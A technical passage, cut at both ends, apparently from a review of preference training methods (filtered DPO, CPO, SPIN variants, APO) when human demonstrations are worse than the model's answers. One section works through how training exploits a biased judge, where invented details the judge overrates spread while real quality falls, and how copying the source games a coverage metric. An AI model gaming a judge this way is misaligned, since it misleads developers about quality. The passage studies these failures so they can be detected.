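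Some of these scores are not very reliable. A single annotator rated all the translations into Czech, and the annotators for Chinese agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. A researcher who re-examined 40 documents in Serbian found correct passages marked as errors and thought the official scores might have been too low for the human translation. It also had more especially natural, idiomatic phrasing than most of the machine translations, but the official method gives no credit for such phrasing. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly beat the human translation in the new evaluation too.

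WMT has since announced that any reference translations for a 2026 task on judging translations automatically would be machine output that people had edited or that software had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). The change may have been partly to save money, but it also fits the 2025 results. If a machine's draft is often better than a translation written from scratch, a translator may achieve more by correcting the draft.

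### Hurried work and the best experts

Experts may write poor demonstrations simply because they are in a hurry. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 doctors scored answers to 85 questions about care after a hospital stay, without knowing who had written them. They rated the answers from every version of the AI system above those written by doctors. The paper's explanation is that doctors know what advice to give but don't have time to write it all down.

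Time limits can't fully explain the quality of experts' demonstrations, since the doctors in HealthBench Professional could take as long as they wanted. But even without a time limit, an expert who earns a fixed fee per answer has the same incentive to stop early as a crowdworker.

WMT 2024 gives a small example of how revision can improve expert translations. An automatic check gave the human translations into Russian and Hindi the lowest scores. The Russian agency revised its translations, which then finished in the top group. The Hindi agency replied that its translations were flawless, but annotators later put them in the third group. Even the better references get less checking than a published novel or a sworn translation, as Kocmi and colleagues note in their 2025 report, so they don't show the best that translators can do.

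Experts also differ in skill. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight doctors with an AI system called Doctorina on primary care cases. Doctorina's first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis more often than any doctor's, but its lead ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points depending on the doctor. Each doctor saw at most 30 cases, so 6.7 points is a difference of only about two cases, and the best doctor may have been as good as the system. Part of the spread could come from differences between the sets of cases.

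Buying several expert answers to each prompt and keeping the best would improve the demonstrations. Suppose that experts' answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the model's answers vary as much but are half a point better on average. The model then beats a randomly chosen expert answer 64% of the time, but it beats the best of three only 39% of the time. Buying three answers triples the cost of writing, and somebody still has to recognize the best one.

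### From evaluations to training data

A win rate in an evaluation can be higher or lower than the inversion rate in a real set of expert demonstrations. GDPval's professionals had to pass an interview and a test, and every task went through at least three rounds of human review. A company that needs 50,000 demonstrations is unlikely to take as much care, so its experts' answers may be worse. But companies also have good reason to buy demonstrations for tasks that their models can't yet do, which lowers the inversion rate.

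The inversion rate also depends on which model is compared with the experts. Evaluations usually report the strongest model available, often with web search and other tools, whereas the model in training may be much weaker. The professionals' work roughly tied with Claude Opus 4.1's, but the inversion rate would have been far lower with GPT-4o.

Average scores also don't show how many individual pairs are inverted. Suppose the difference between the best system's score and the translator's varies from passage to passage with a standard deviation of 15 points. Given the averages in the WMT table, the system would then beat the translator on 81% of passages into Russian, 61% into Czech, and even 25% into Icelandic, where the translators had their largest lead. So a dataset probably contains many inverted pairs even if its experts are clearly better than the model. If the experts are worse on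 average, the model could still learn from some of their demonstrations.

Someone has to review the demonstrations to find those, and having an expert review a demonstration costs less than having one write it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that each of their 220 pieces of work cost an average of $361 to produce, based on typical wages, and $86 to review. For the price of one new demonstration, a developer could have an expert check about four that it already owns.

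## Removing pairs in which the model's answer is better

If a judge finds that the model's answer is better than the demonstration, the simplest fix is to remove the pair. This is also the smallest change, since the remaining pairs keep their labels and the loss function stays the same. Filtering keeps the model from learning to prefer some worse answers, but it doesn't add better answers to learn from.

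### How filtered DPO works

Morimura and colleagues designed filtered DPO because they think weak chosen answers do the most harm. It runs as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on demonstrations.
2. Train a reward model $r$ on the preference pairs.
3. Before each epoch, have the current model write one new answer $y$ to every prompt still in the dataset.
4. Score $y$ and the pair's chosen response $y_w$ with the reward model. If $r(x,y) > r(x,y_w)$, delete the pair for good.
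5. Train on the remaining pairs with ordinary DPO for one epoch, then return to step 3.

The new answer is used only for comparison, and the model never trains on it. The comparison does not include the pair's rejected response.

Step 2 would fail on pairs labelled by authorship, because the reward model would learn to recognize human text. It would then score nearly every demonstration above the language model's new answer, and the filter would delete almost nothing. A developer with such data needs a reward model trained on genuine comparisons.

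### The experiments

Morimura and colleagues first tested the method on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for research on preference training, with small models from the Pythia family. For half of the prompts, a larger "gold" reward model picked the better of two answers from the SFT model as the chosen response. For the other half, it picked the best of 16. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on this mixture did about as well as ordinary DPO on best-of-16 data alone. Filtering also improved a 160-million-parameter model by about 4% when all the chosen responses were the better of two.

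The filter removes more of the weaker half than of the stronger half. If the model hasn't changed, its new answer beats the better of two earlier ones a third of the time, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best. It beats the best of 16 only one time in 17. In general, the best of $n$ earlier answers beats all of $k$ new ones with probability $n/(n+k)$. Eight comparisons by a perfect judge would therefore leave 20% of the weaker half and 67% of the stronger half, and less of both if the model had improved in the meantime.

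The second test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") data. To simulate a project with few good human answers, Morimura and colleagues kept the original answers for only some prompts. For the rest, the SFT model wrote pairs of answers and the gold reward model labelled them. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's.

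| Data | Share of original answers | DPO | Filtered DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 25% | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmless | 25% | 89.1% | 94.4% |
| Helpful | 50% | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Harmless | 50% | 85.6% | 95.5% |

Two people also judged the 25% models' answers to 50 prompts from each set, without knowing which model had written each answer. They preferred filtered DPO in 66% of the helpful comparisons and 60% of the harmless ones. With so few prompts, the second figure could easily be due to chance.

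Filtering did not make training longer overall. A filtered run took about 2.5 days, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary one, because its later epochs had less data. Morimura and colleagues compared the filtered runs to DPO on the full dataset, but not to DPO on a dataset with the same number of pairs removed at random. The filtered runs could also last up to twice as many epochs, though with fewer training steps in total. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the smaller dataset or the different schedule.

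They tried two ways of making the filter more cautious. The first was to delete a pair only if the new answer won by a margin. Larger margins made deletions more accurate but kept more pairs with weak chosen responses, and results were best with no margin. The second was to sample the new answers less randomly, so that their quality would vary less. This didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because the filter then compared the chosen responses with answers unlike those the model normally writes. More surprisingly, smaller reward models worked better than larger ones.

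People judged the responses in these experiments, but none of the chosen responses was a commissioned human demonstration. The SFT model generated all the AlpacaFarm pairs. For the HH data, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an interface in which crowdworkers chose between two model responses, and *Constitutional AI* (2022) calls the pairs "model-generated".

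So the evidence applies to human text only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for the judge. In the AlpacaFarm test, the chosen response and the new answer came from versions of the same model and probably had similar styles. A human demonstration differs from the model's answer in style as well as quality, so a judge biased toward the model's style would remove good demonstrations. The largest of these models is also very small by 2026 standards.

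### What disappears from the dataset

As the model improves, a filter deletes more pairs, and it deletes a larger share of those for easy prompts than for hard ones. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 demonstrations for easy, medium and hard prompts. In three successive rounds, the model beats 50%, 60% and 75% of the remaining demonstrations for easy prompts. For medium prompts the figures are 25%, 40% and 50%, and for hard ones 5%, 10% and 20%.

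| Pairs left | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Hard prompts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| After round 1 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,900 | 6,900 | 28% |
| After round 2 | 800 | 1,800 | 1,710 | 4,310 | 40% |
| After round 3 | 200 | 900 | 1,368 | 2,468 | 55% |

The shift towards hard prompts is partly welcome, because the model can still learn from the demonstrations for those prompts. But the 200 easy pairs left at the end can do little to keep its answers to easy prompts from drifting.

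Much of the shrinkage comes from making deletions permanent. If the filter started from the full dataset each round, and the same rates applied to previously dropped pairs, 4,600 pairs would remain in the third round.

Permanent deletion also makes luck matter more, because a single unusually good sample from the model is enough to remove a demonstration. A demonstration that is better than 90% of the model's answers survives one comparison 90% of the time but eight comparisons only 43% of the time, even if the model never improves.

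Drawing five samples and deleting the pair only if at least three beat the demonstration would raise the pair's chance of remaining after eight rounds to 93%. For a demonstration that loses to 70% of the model's answers, the same rule would raise the chance of deletion in the first round from 70% to 84%. It would require five times as much sampling.

The judge's mistakes accumulate too. Morimura and colleagues found that their dataset shrank exponentially and that the filter caught a falling share of the weak chosen responses. The reward model used as the judge stays fixed, so responses it badly overrates keep passing the filter and make up a growing share of the remaining data. A perfect judge would remove the last pair once the model had beaten every demonstration, and training would sensibly end there. A real judge may instead leave a small set of pairs it has misjudged, and the model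 would continue training on them.

### Filtering self-play pairs

Applying such a filter to SPIN raises a question that hardly matters for ordinary preference data, where a judge has already ordered each pair. The filter can compare the demonstration with the sample that the pair rejects, or with a separate sample, as filtered DPO does. In the earlier three-answer example, the model's answers average 6.5 and the demonstrations 5.0. A perfect judge would leave these pairs:

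| Keep the pair if the demonstration is at least as good as | Pairs kept | Average chosen | Average rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no filter) | 100% | 5.00 | 6.50 |
| a separate sample | 42% | 6.14 | 6.50 |
| the rejected sample | 42% | 6.14 | 4.57 |
| both | 26% | 7.20 | 5.64 |

Comparing each demonstration with a separate sample removes many weak demonstrations, but the rejected answers are still better on average than the chosen ones. Comparing it with the rejected sample instead removes every inverted pair, so training then favours better answers. But the surviving demonstrations average only 6.14, so plain SFT on them would still make this model's answers worse. Adding the second comparison raises their average above the model's own, but leaves only a quarter of the data.

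Recent filters for self-play mostly compare the demonstration with the rejected sample, which is easiest when a program can judge them. For example, one version of FormulaSPIN trains only on pairs in which the rejected formula gives a wrong result. By Xie's counts, this would leave 11.5% of the samples in the first round and 9.9% in the fourth. The pool shrinks slowly because Xie's algorithm starts each round from the full dataset, so a prompt dropped in one round can return in a later one.

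This filter mainly removes pairs in which the two answers are equally good, rather than pairs in which the model's is better. It counts a formula as correct if its result matches the reference's, so when the reference is wrong and the model is right, training still penalizes the model's formula in full.

*SPFT-SQL* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to database queries. It multiplies both implicit rewards by 0 if the model's query returns the same result as the reference query, and by 1 if it doesn't. Multiplying by 0 makes the pair's loss a constant, so the pair has no effect on training. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% before training, 44.3% after SFT, 21.0% after plain SPIN and 54.0% after SPFT-SQL.

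The filter can't account for all of SPFT-SQL's improvement, because the method also generates new questions and queries to train on. It is also unclear whether rejecting correct queries caused SPIN's collapse, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. On Spider, an easier benchmark, the model was right 72.4% of the time before training, so SPIN should have rejected more correct queries and lowered the score more. Yet the score fell only to 67.6%. Zhang and colleagues' other explanation, overfitting to the same questions, may matter more. Xie also doubts that rejecting correct queries caused the collapse, arguing that differently written SQL queries rarely return identical results. That seems too strong, since a join and a subquery can often answer the same question.

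When no program can check the answers, a filter can still avoid doubtful comparisons. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, estimates how uncertain each preference is and favours the reliable ones for training. Its labels come from the current policy and reward models, so the method would need an outside judge to find inverted pairs in data labelled by authorship. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* calls for a filter that chooses valuable samples before the model generates anything. This would save computing time, but the filter would have no current model answer to compare with the demonstration.

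The method of Yang and colleagues keeps every pair and swaps the labels when the model's answer scores higher, although Wang and colleagues describe it as selectively filtering the model's samples. The first round is plain SPIN. From the second round on, GPT-4o-mini scores both answers from 0 to 100, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response, with ties going to the dataset's answer. On Zephyr-7B, the average over six benchmarks rose from 58.7 to 61.2 with this method, while plain SPIN peaked at 59.6 after one round and fell to 58.6 after three.

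The method also adds trainable noise to the reference model's probabilities for rejected answers, which accounts for part of the gain. Yang and colleagues tested the new labels without the noise and found that they still beat plain SPIN in each round. The labels helped most in the third round, when the model's answers won most often against the dataset's, as one would expect if inverted pairs had been doing harm.

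In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a prompt advertises a red wine "in Stylish Wooden Box" and asks for a description of the box. The SPIN-trained model replied that it didn't have the details. The model trained with the new method described the box's dimensions, hinged lid and felt lining, none of which the advertisement mentions. Yang and colleagues present this as the better answer. A filter that relied on a judge with the same preference would delete demonstrations in which the writer honestly admits to not knowing, though it wouldn't train a model on the invented details.

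## Ranking human and model answers afresh

Filtering uses a judge only to discard pairs, while relabelling also uses it to decide the labels. The judge scores the demonstration alongside one or more other answers to the prompt, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response. A demonstration that loses can become the rejected response, so the model can still learn from prompts on which it writes better than people. The label swap that Yang and colleagues added to SPIN is the simplest version. The best-known version that includes human text comes from machine translation.

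### Contrastive Preference Optimization

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), set out to improve ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model that had already learned from human translations. They used FLORES-200, a collection of sentences with professional translations, and paired English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. Each language pair has 2,009 sentences. With both directions, that makes about 20,000 examples. The data came together as follows:

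1. For each source sentence, collect three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA.
2. Score all three with two metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, and average the two scores.
3. Make the best translation the chosen response and the worst the rejected one. Drop the one in the middle.

Both metrics are models with about 10 billion parameters. They score a translation using only the source sentence, so they can score the human reference like any other candidate. The references supplied 17% to 27% of the data, depending on the language, though Xu and colleagues don't say whether this counts only the chosen translations.

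They then trained ALMA for one epoch with the loss

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the reference policy, which saves memory and time because only one model has to run. The second is the SFT loss on the chosen translation. It counters a side effect of DPO-like training, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable along with the rejected one.

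Xu and colleagues justify the first term with a bound. Suppose DPO's reference policy were an ideal one, $\pi_w$, that always gives the chosen translation. Write $a = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)^\beta$, $b = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)^\beta$ and $c = \pi_w(y_l \mid x)^\beta$. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$-\log a - \log c + \log(ac + b).$$

The middle term doesn't depend on the model being trained. Since $c \le 1$, the other two add up to at most $-\log a + \log(a+b)$, which is the first term of the CPO loss. But a policy that always produces the chosen translation assigns the rejected one zero probability, which makes $-\log c$ infinite. The experiments justify using this loss better than the bound does.

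### How often the human translation lost

Before any training, Xu and colleagues checked how the references compared with the machine translations. The percentages are averages over the five languages.

| Direction | Metric | Reference's score | ALMA's score | ALMA beats the reference | GPT-4 beats the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | KIWI-XXL | 85.31 | 88.33 | 73.24% | 79.43% |
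| Into English | XCOMET | 88.82 | 92.68 | 60.17% | 54.25% |
| Out of English | KIWI-XXL | 87.85 | 85.62 | 42.15% | 49.13% |
| Out of English | XCOMET | 94.42 | 93.07 | 35.46% | 38.09% |

Always labelling the human translation as the better one would have contradicted these judges' preferences in most of the pairs translated into English and in well over a third of those translated out of English.

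The half of the audit that looks worst for people, however, doesn't test human translators. Goyal, Gao and colleagues (2021) report in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* that every source sentence in the original collection came from an English-language Wikimedia site and was translated from English by professionals. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes the same procedure for FLORES-200, with a few exceptions for languages that were easier to translate from something other than English. So for Chinese-to-English translation, the "reference" is the original English sentence and the "source" is a professional's Chinese translation of it. The metrics measure how well each English sentence fits the Chinese, so anything the translator added, dropped or got wrong counts against the original English.

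Xu and colleagues fault the English reference "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" for leaving out the full name of the CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, which ALMA and GPT-4 both give. *Fingerspelling within Sign Language Translation* (2024) lists the sentence with its neighbours, and the one before it had already given the full name, reporting that Martelly swore in a new Provisional Electoral Council (CEP).

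The Chinese version has a worse problem. It says that Martelly, who was Haiti's president, had been selected for the council for the fifth time. ALMA and GPT-4 both carried that mistake into English, so the supposedly flawed reference is the only true one of the three English sentences. The bad human translation in this example is the Chinese one, and a metric given only the Chinese sentence and an English translation of it can't detect that.

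The WMT test sets that Xu and colleagues used allow a rough check, because the text to be translated was originally written in the source language. On FLORES, ALMA led the references by 3.0 KIWI-XXL points when translating into English and trailed them by 2.2 when translating out of English. On the WMT sets, it led by 1.4 and trailed by 0.8. The difference between the two directions shrinks from 5.2 points to 2.2, and on XCOMET from 5.2 to 1.1. The test sets also differ in topics and translators, but the origin of FLORES probably explains a large part of the asymmetry. Some of the rest may arise because language models write English best.

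The half that translates out of English is the fair test of human translators, and its references scored higher on average than ALMA on both metrics. ALMA still scored higher on 35% to 42% of sentences, which would mean many inverted pairs. Even these figures are uncertain, because ALMA had already trained on part of FLORES, which may have raised its scores, and because no human raters checked the metrics' scores for the references.

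### What the new ranking did for the model

The table gives average scores on the WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022.

| | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 86.58 | 82.07 | 92.25 |
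| CPO | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |
| GPT-4 | 82.60 | 89.41 | 83.83 | 93.23 |
| Human references | 80.10 | 85.77 | 83.47 | 92.85 |

When translating from English, the CPO-trained model scored higher than both GPT-4 and the human references, which had supplied many of its training examples. Training ALMA with DPO on the same pairs made it slightly worse. When Xu and colleagues added the likelihood term to DPO, ALMA clearly improved, so that term seems to matter more than dropping the reference policy.

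The quality of the rejected translations also mattered. Xu and colleagues replaced each one with a copy of the chosen translation that had words deleted or swapped at random. With these replacements, the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English reached only 83.13, and most of the gain was lost. A strong model seldom drops words at random, so it has little to learn from rejecting such text and can learn more from rejecting a translation that is nearly right.

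Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the training data and to score the results, so the gains could reflect the metrics' biases. When they ranked the candidates with only one of the two metrics, scores on the other rose almost as much. But each version scored highest on the metric used to choose its data, by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and the two metrics belong to the same family. Scores on BLEURT, a metric from outside that family, rose by about a point in each translation direction. Xu and colleagues also argue that CPO's gain can't come from the metrics' biases, because SFT and DPO on the same data often failed to raise the scores. That inference is weak, since a method that learns more from a ranking also learns more of its flaws.

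BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, fell from 31.87 to 27.03 for translations out of English. Xu and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong models, and a good translation can differ from the reference. But a drop that large would also be consistent with a model that had learned to score higher on the metrics without translating better.

Human judgement is the best evidence that the gains were real. Four bilingual speakers rated ALMA's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences before and after CPO, on a scale from 0 to 6, without knowing which version was which. The average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. The new version won 37.5% of the comparisons, the old one won 22.2%, and the rest were ties. The published win ratios of 77.8% and 62.5% are higher because they count every tie as a win for both versions. Only one person rated each sentence, and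 the test didn't cover translation out of English, where KIWI-XXL rose most and BLEU fell sharply.

### Whether human text belongs among the candidates

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same model and data but varied where the chosen translation came from. The table shows scores after CPO on XCOMET and on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference.

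| Source of the chosen translation | XCOMET, into English | XCOMET, out of English | chrF, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ALMA before training) | 87.80 | 91.91 | 49.49 |
| Always the reference | 78.51 | 88.89 | 42.50 |
| Always the reference, and only pairs in which XCOMET scores it higher | 81.95 | 86.97 | 39.81 |
| Best of reference, GPT-4 and ALMA | 89.95 | 92.75 | 47.69 |
| Best of GPT-4 and ALMA | 89.91 | 92.44 | 50.67 |
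| ALMA's own samples | 89.58 | 92.87 | 49.11 |

The method in the second row amounts to labelling by authorship, and it did severe damage. Adding a filter against inverted pairs, as in the third row, improved translation into English but made translation out of English even worse. If XCOMET can be trusted to find inverted pairs, then they can't be the whole problem. The training also failed to make the model's translations more like the references, since chrF fell by almost ten points. SFT on the references did no such harm, with XCOMET scores of 88.04 and 92.35.

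CPO probably makes this worse because it has no reference policy. In the earlier example of two 100-token answers, the model gave each token of its own answer a probability of 0.6 and each token of the human one 0.5. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on such a pair, whichever answer is chosen. CPO with $\beta = 0.1$ starts with 0.86 if the human answer is chosen and 0.14 if the model's is. It therefore gives the most weight to pairs that favour unfamiliar human text. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (2025) reports a similar failure with Lebanese Arabic, where CPO that used the model's own translations as the rejected answers did worse than SFT and often worse than no training.

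When preferences are set by the metric, human translations appear among both the preferred and the rejected answers, so authorship no longer predicts the label. But the human references then added little. Leaving them out lowered XCOMET by 0.3 points for translation out of English and barely changed it for translation into English, while chrF rose instead of falling. Training on ALMA's own samples worked about as well as training on the mixed candidates. For the version using only ALMA's samples, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues drew 50 translations of each sentence and got the best results by pairing a very good one with one only moderately worse than ALMA's usual output.

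*Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) used a different method to rank translations, with the aim of stopping ALMA from leaving things out or making them up. The researchers compared human translations with those of ChatGPT and DeepL (Google Translate replaced DeepL for Icelandic). They scored each translation by the share of source words that a word-alignment program matched to words in the translation. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human ones were again rejected.

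This score measures coverage, which is only one part of quality. A good translator may merge two phrases or drop a redundant word, which lowers the score. After DPO on about 20,000 of these pairs, BLEU rose slightly overall, but COMET, another learned metric, fell. Three volunteers compared translations of 100 difficult Chinese sentences and preferred the new model's in 39.7% of cases and the old model's in 11.3%. The share of translations without omissions rose from 56% to 80%. But Wu and colleagues had picked those sentences because the old model scored worst on them, so an equally good model with different weak spots would also have looked better.

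Some current methods leave human answers out of the ranking. In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a document, writes a question about it and samples up to 32 answers. The same model then writes a list of criteria, scores the answers using the human-written document as a source of facts rather than as an answer to imitate, and trains by DPO to prefer the best answer to the worst. On 500 health questions, the model's score rose from 26.7 to 29.6, and the score of a version that had already learned to follow instructions rose from 40.4 to 41.1.

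### When the judge makes mistakes

Relabelling replaces the errors of authorship labels with the judge's errors. Suppose the judge puts a share $e$ of pairs in the wrong order, and is equally likely to do so whichever answer is better. If the labels stay as they are, a share $p$ of them is wrong. After relabelling, the share is $e$. A filter keeps a pair only if the judge favours the demonstration, so it keeps $(1-p)(1-e)$ correct pairs and $pe$ inverted ones, and the share of wrong labels is

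$$\frac{pe}{pe + (1-p)(1-e)}.$$

With $e = 20\%$, the results are:

| | $p = 10\%$ | $p = 30\%$ | $p = 70\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels if left alone | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong labels if relabelled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong labels if filtered | 2.7% | 9.7% | 37% |
| Pairs left after filtering | 74% | 62% | 38% |

Relabelling reduces the share of errors only if $e < p$, so it makes the data worse when the demonstrations are good and the judge is mediocre. Filtering reduces the share of errors whenever the judge is right more than half the time. It leaves a smaller share than relabelling if $p$ is below 50%, but a larger one once the model beats most of the demonstrations.

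Filtering also shrinks the dataset. If all quality gaps are equally large, the total push towards quality per original pair is $1-2p$ with the old labels, $1-2e$ with new ones and $1-p-e$ with a filter. The filter's total is the average of the other two. At $p = 30\%$ and $e = 20\%$, the three totals are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5.

Filtering and relabelling differ more in their effect on style. After filtering, the demonstration is the chosen response in every remaining pair, so every pair pushes the model towards features found only in human text. After relabelling at $p = 30\%$, the demonstration is chosen in 62% of pairs and rejected in 38%, so the net push towards those features falls from 1.0 to 0.24. This may be why the filtered references still did so much harm in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiment, while the relabelled ones didn't.

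A developer doesn't know $p$, the true share of inverted pairs, only the share that the judge calls inverted. If the judge's error rate is $e$, that share is $p(1-e) + (1-p)e$. With $p = 10\%$ and $e = 20\%$, the reported share is 26%, and relabelling the data to match the judge would double the number of errors. Relabelling helps only if the reported share is above $2e(1-e)$, which is 32% at $e = 20\%$. For the FLORES pairs out of English, the reported share was 35.46% with XCOMET and 42.15% with KIWI-XXL. Leaving ties aside, these shares would justify relabelling ALMA's pairs with the references only if XCOMET's error rate were below about 23% and KIWI-XXL's below about 30%, but nobody measured those rates on FLORES.

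Real judges make most of their random errors on close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm. Comparing the best candidate with the worst avoids many of these pairs. If the judge's random error varies as much as the answers' true quality, and both follow a normal distribution, the judge misorders 25% of ordinary pairs but 15% of pairs made of the answers it ranks best and worst out of three. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they checked their 7-billion-parameter judge against GPT-4o-mini. The two models' full rankings had a correlation of 0.34, but they agreed on 85% of the best-against-worst pairs. GPT-4o-mini makes mistakes too, so the judge's true error rate could be higher or lower than the 15% disagreement.

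### Mistakes that training exploits

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A biased judge repeats its mistakes in every round, and training makes the model produce more of the answers that the judge overrates.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain an invented detail. The detail makes an answer one point worse, but the judge scores it one point higher. If the answers are otherwise equally good, an exact round of judged DPO with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of such an answer by about 2.7. Over three rounds, their share grows to 12.5%, 28% and then 51%. The judge's average score rises by 0.46 points, while real quality falls by the same amount. The judge's error rate also rises, because it gets a pair backwards whenever exactly one of the two answers has the invented detail. This happens in 9.5% of random pairs at the start and 50% at the end. An error rate measured before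 training can therefore be badly out of date a few rounds later.

A "translation" that copies the source sentence can get a high coverage score from Wu and colleagues' program, because the program matches words with themselves. They therefore removed chosen translations that overlapped too much with the source. This kind of rule works for a weakness that someone has already noticed.

It is hard to say whether CPO exploited weaknesses in its metrics. Xu and colleagues ranked their candidates once and trained for a single epoch, which left little opportunity for new weaknesses to be exploited. In the repeat experiment, chrF rose together with XCOMET when the references were left out, which suggests that the loss of overlap came mainly from how CPO handled the human text. Still, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues advise caution about evaluating a model with the same metric used to choose its training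 data.

A safer procedure adds a second judge, from a different developer, that is used only for evaluation. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's stall or fall, the model is probably exploiting the first. People can also re-judge a few hundred pairs in each round to re-estimate $e$ and check whether it has risen above $p$.

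## Changing the loss so that weak demonstrations do less harm

Filtering and relabelling need a judge to compare the answers in every pair. A developer can instead keep the labels and change how the loss uses them. This usually takes less work, but a loss without a measure of quality provides no way to distinguish an inverted pair from a correct one.

### Choosing a direction for the chosen answer

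Training on even a correctly labelled pair can harm a model whose usual answers are better than the pair's chosen answer. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose losses that account for this.

DPO leaves the direction open. Its loss falls whenever the chosen answer's implicit reward, $s_w$, gains on the rejected answer's, $s_l$, and this can happen while both rise or both fall. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) settles the direction in advance. It has two main variants:

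$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(s_w) + \sigma(s_l), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(s_w) - \sigma(s_w - s_l).$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It is meant for data whose chosen answers are better than the model's. APO-down, which is meant for data whose chosen answers are worse than the model's, lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the rejected one's more. The probability taken from the pair goes to other answers, which helps if the model's usual answers are better than both.

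The first term of APO-down lowers the probability of the chosen answer, and the second raises it. At the start of training these effects cancel exactly, so only the rejected answer loses probability. As the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens, the second term weakens, and the chosen answer starts to lose probability too.

APO-down therefore suits a correctly ordered pair with a weak demonstration. It doesn't correct an inverted pair, because it still trains the model to rank the better answer below the worse one.

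D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. After each of 18 epochs, they tested the model on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The model had scored 41.45% before this training. The table gives the change from that score in percentage points, first for the best epoch and then for the average across epochs.

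| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two by other models, mostly weaker ones | The other one | 1.10 / −0.74 | 0.80 / −1.99 | 2.70 / 0.64 |
| Better of two by the model itself | The other one | 4.00 / 0.56 | 4.65 / 0.02 | 3.65 / 1.60 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision of the model's answer | The model's answer | 0.55 / −1.68 | 7.65 / 2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
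| GPT-4-turbo's own answer | The model's answer | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

With the revisions as training data, APO-zero produced the largest gain in the table, while APO-down, which makes these good revisions less probable, left the model below its starting score even in its best epoch. The averages are more reliable than the best-epoch scores, because choosing the best epoch by its test score inflates every method's result.

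Demonstrations that the model has outgrown most resemble the case in the first row, where APO-down did best, as intended. But on a later version of the test, its best epoch beat DPO's by only half a point, and DPO gained slightly more on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

In the last row, the pairs are labelled by authorship, with GPT-4-turbo in the human's place. Few of these pairs can have been inverted, since GPT-4-turbo scored 17 points higher than the model on the test. Yet all three losses lowered the model's score, while plain SFT on the same chosen answers raised it by 0.49 points on average. On the later version of the test, APO-down left the score roughly unchanged. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a revision keeps most of the original text, so the two answers differ mostly in what was improved. Two independently written answers also differ in many irrelevant ways, and the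 loss trains the model on all of those differences. Human demonstrations would have the same problem, even where they are better than the model's answers.

A real dataset will contain some demonstrations that are better than the model's answers and some that are worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a reward model to choose the loss variant for each pair. But this again requires a judge, and a judge that can identify a weak demonstration could also help replace it.

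### Fixed targets for the implicit reward

Li and colleagues keep SPIN's pairs but give the implicit rewards fixed targets:

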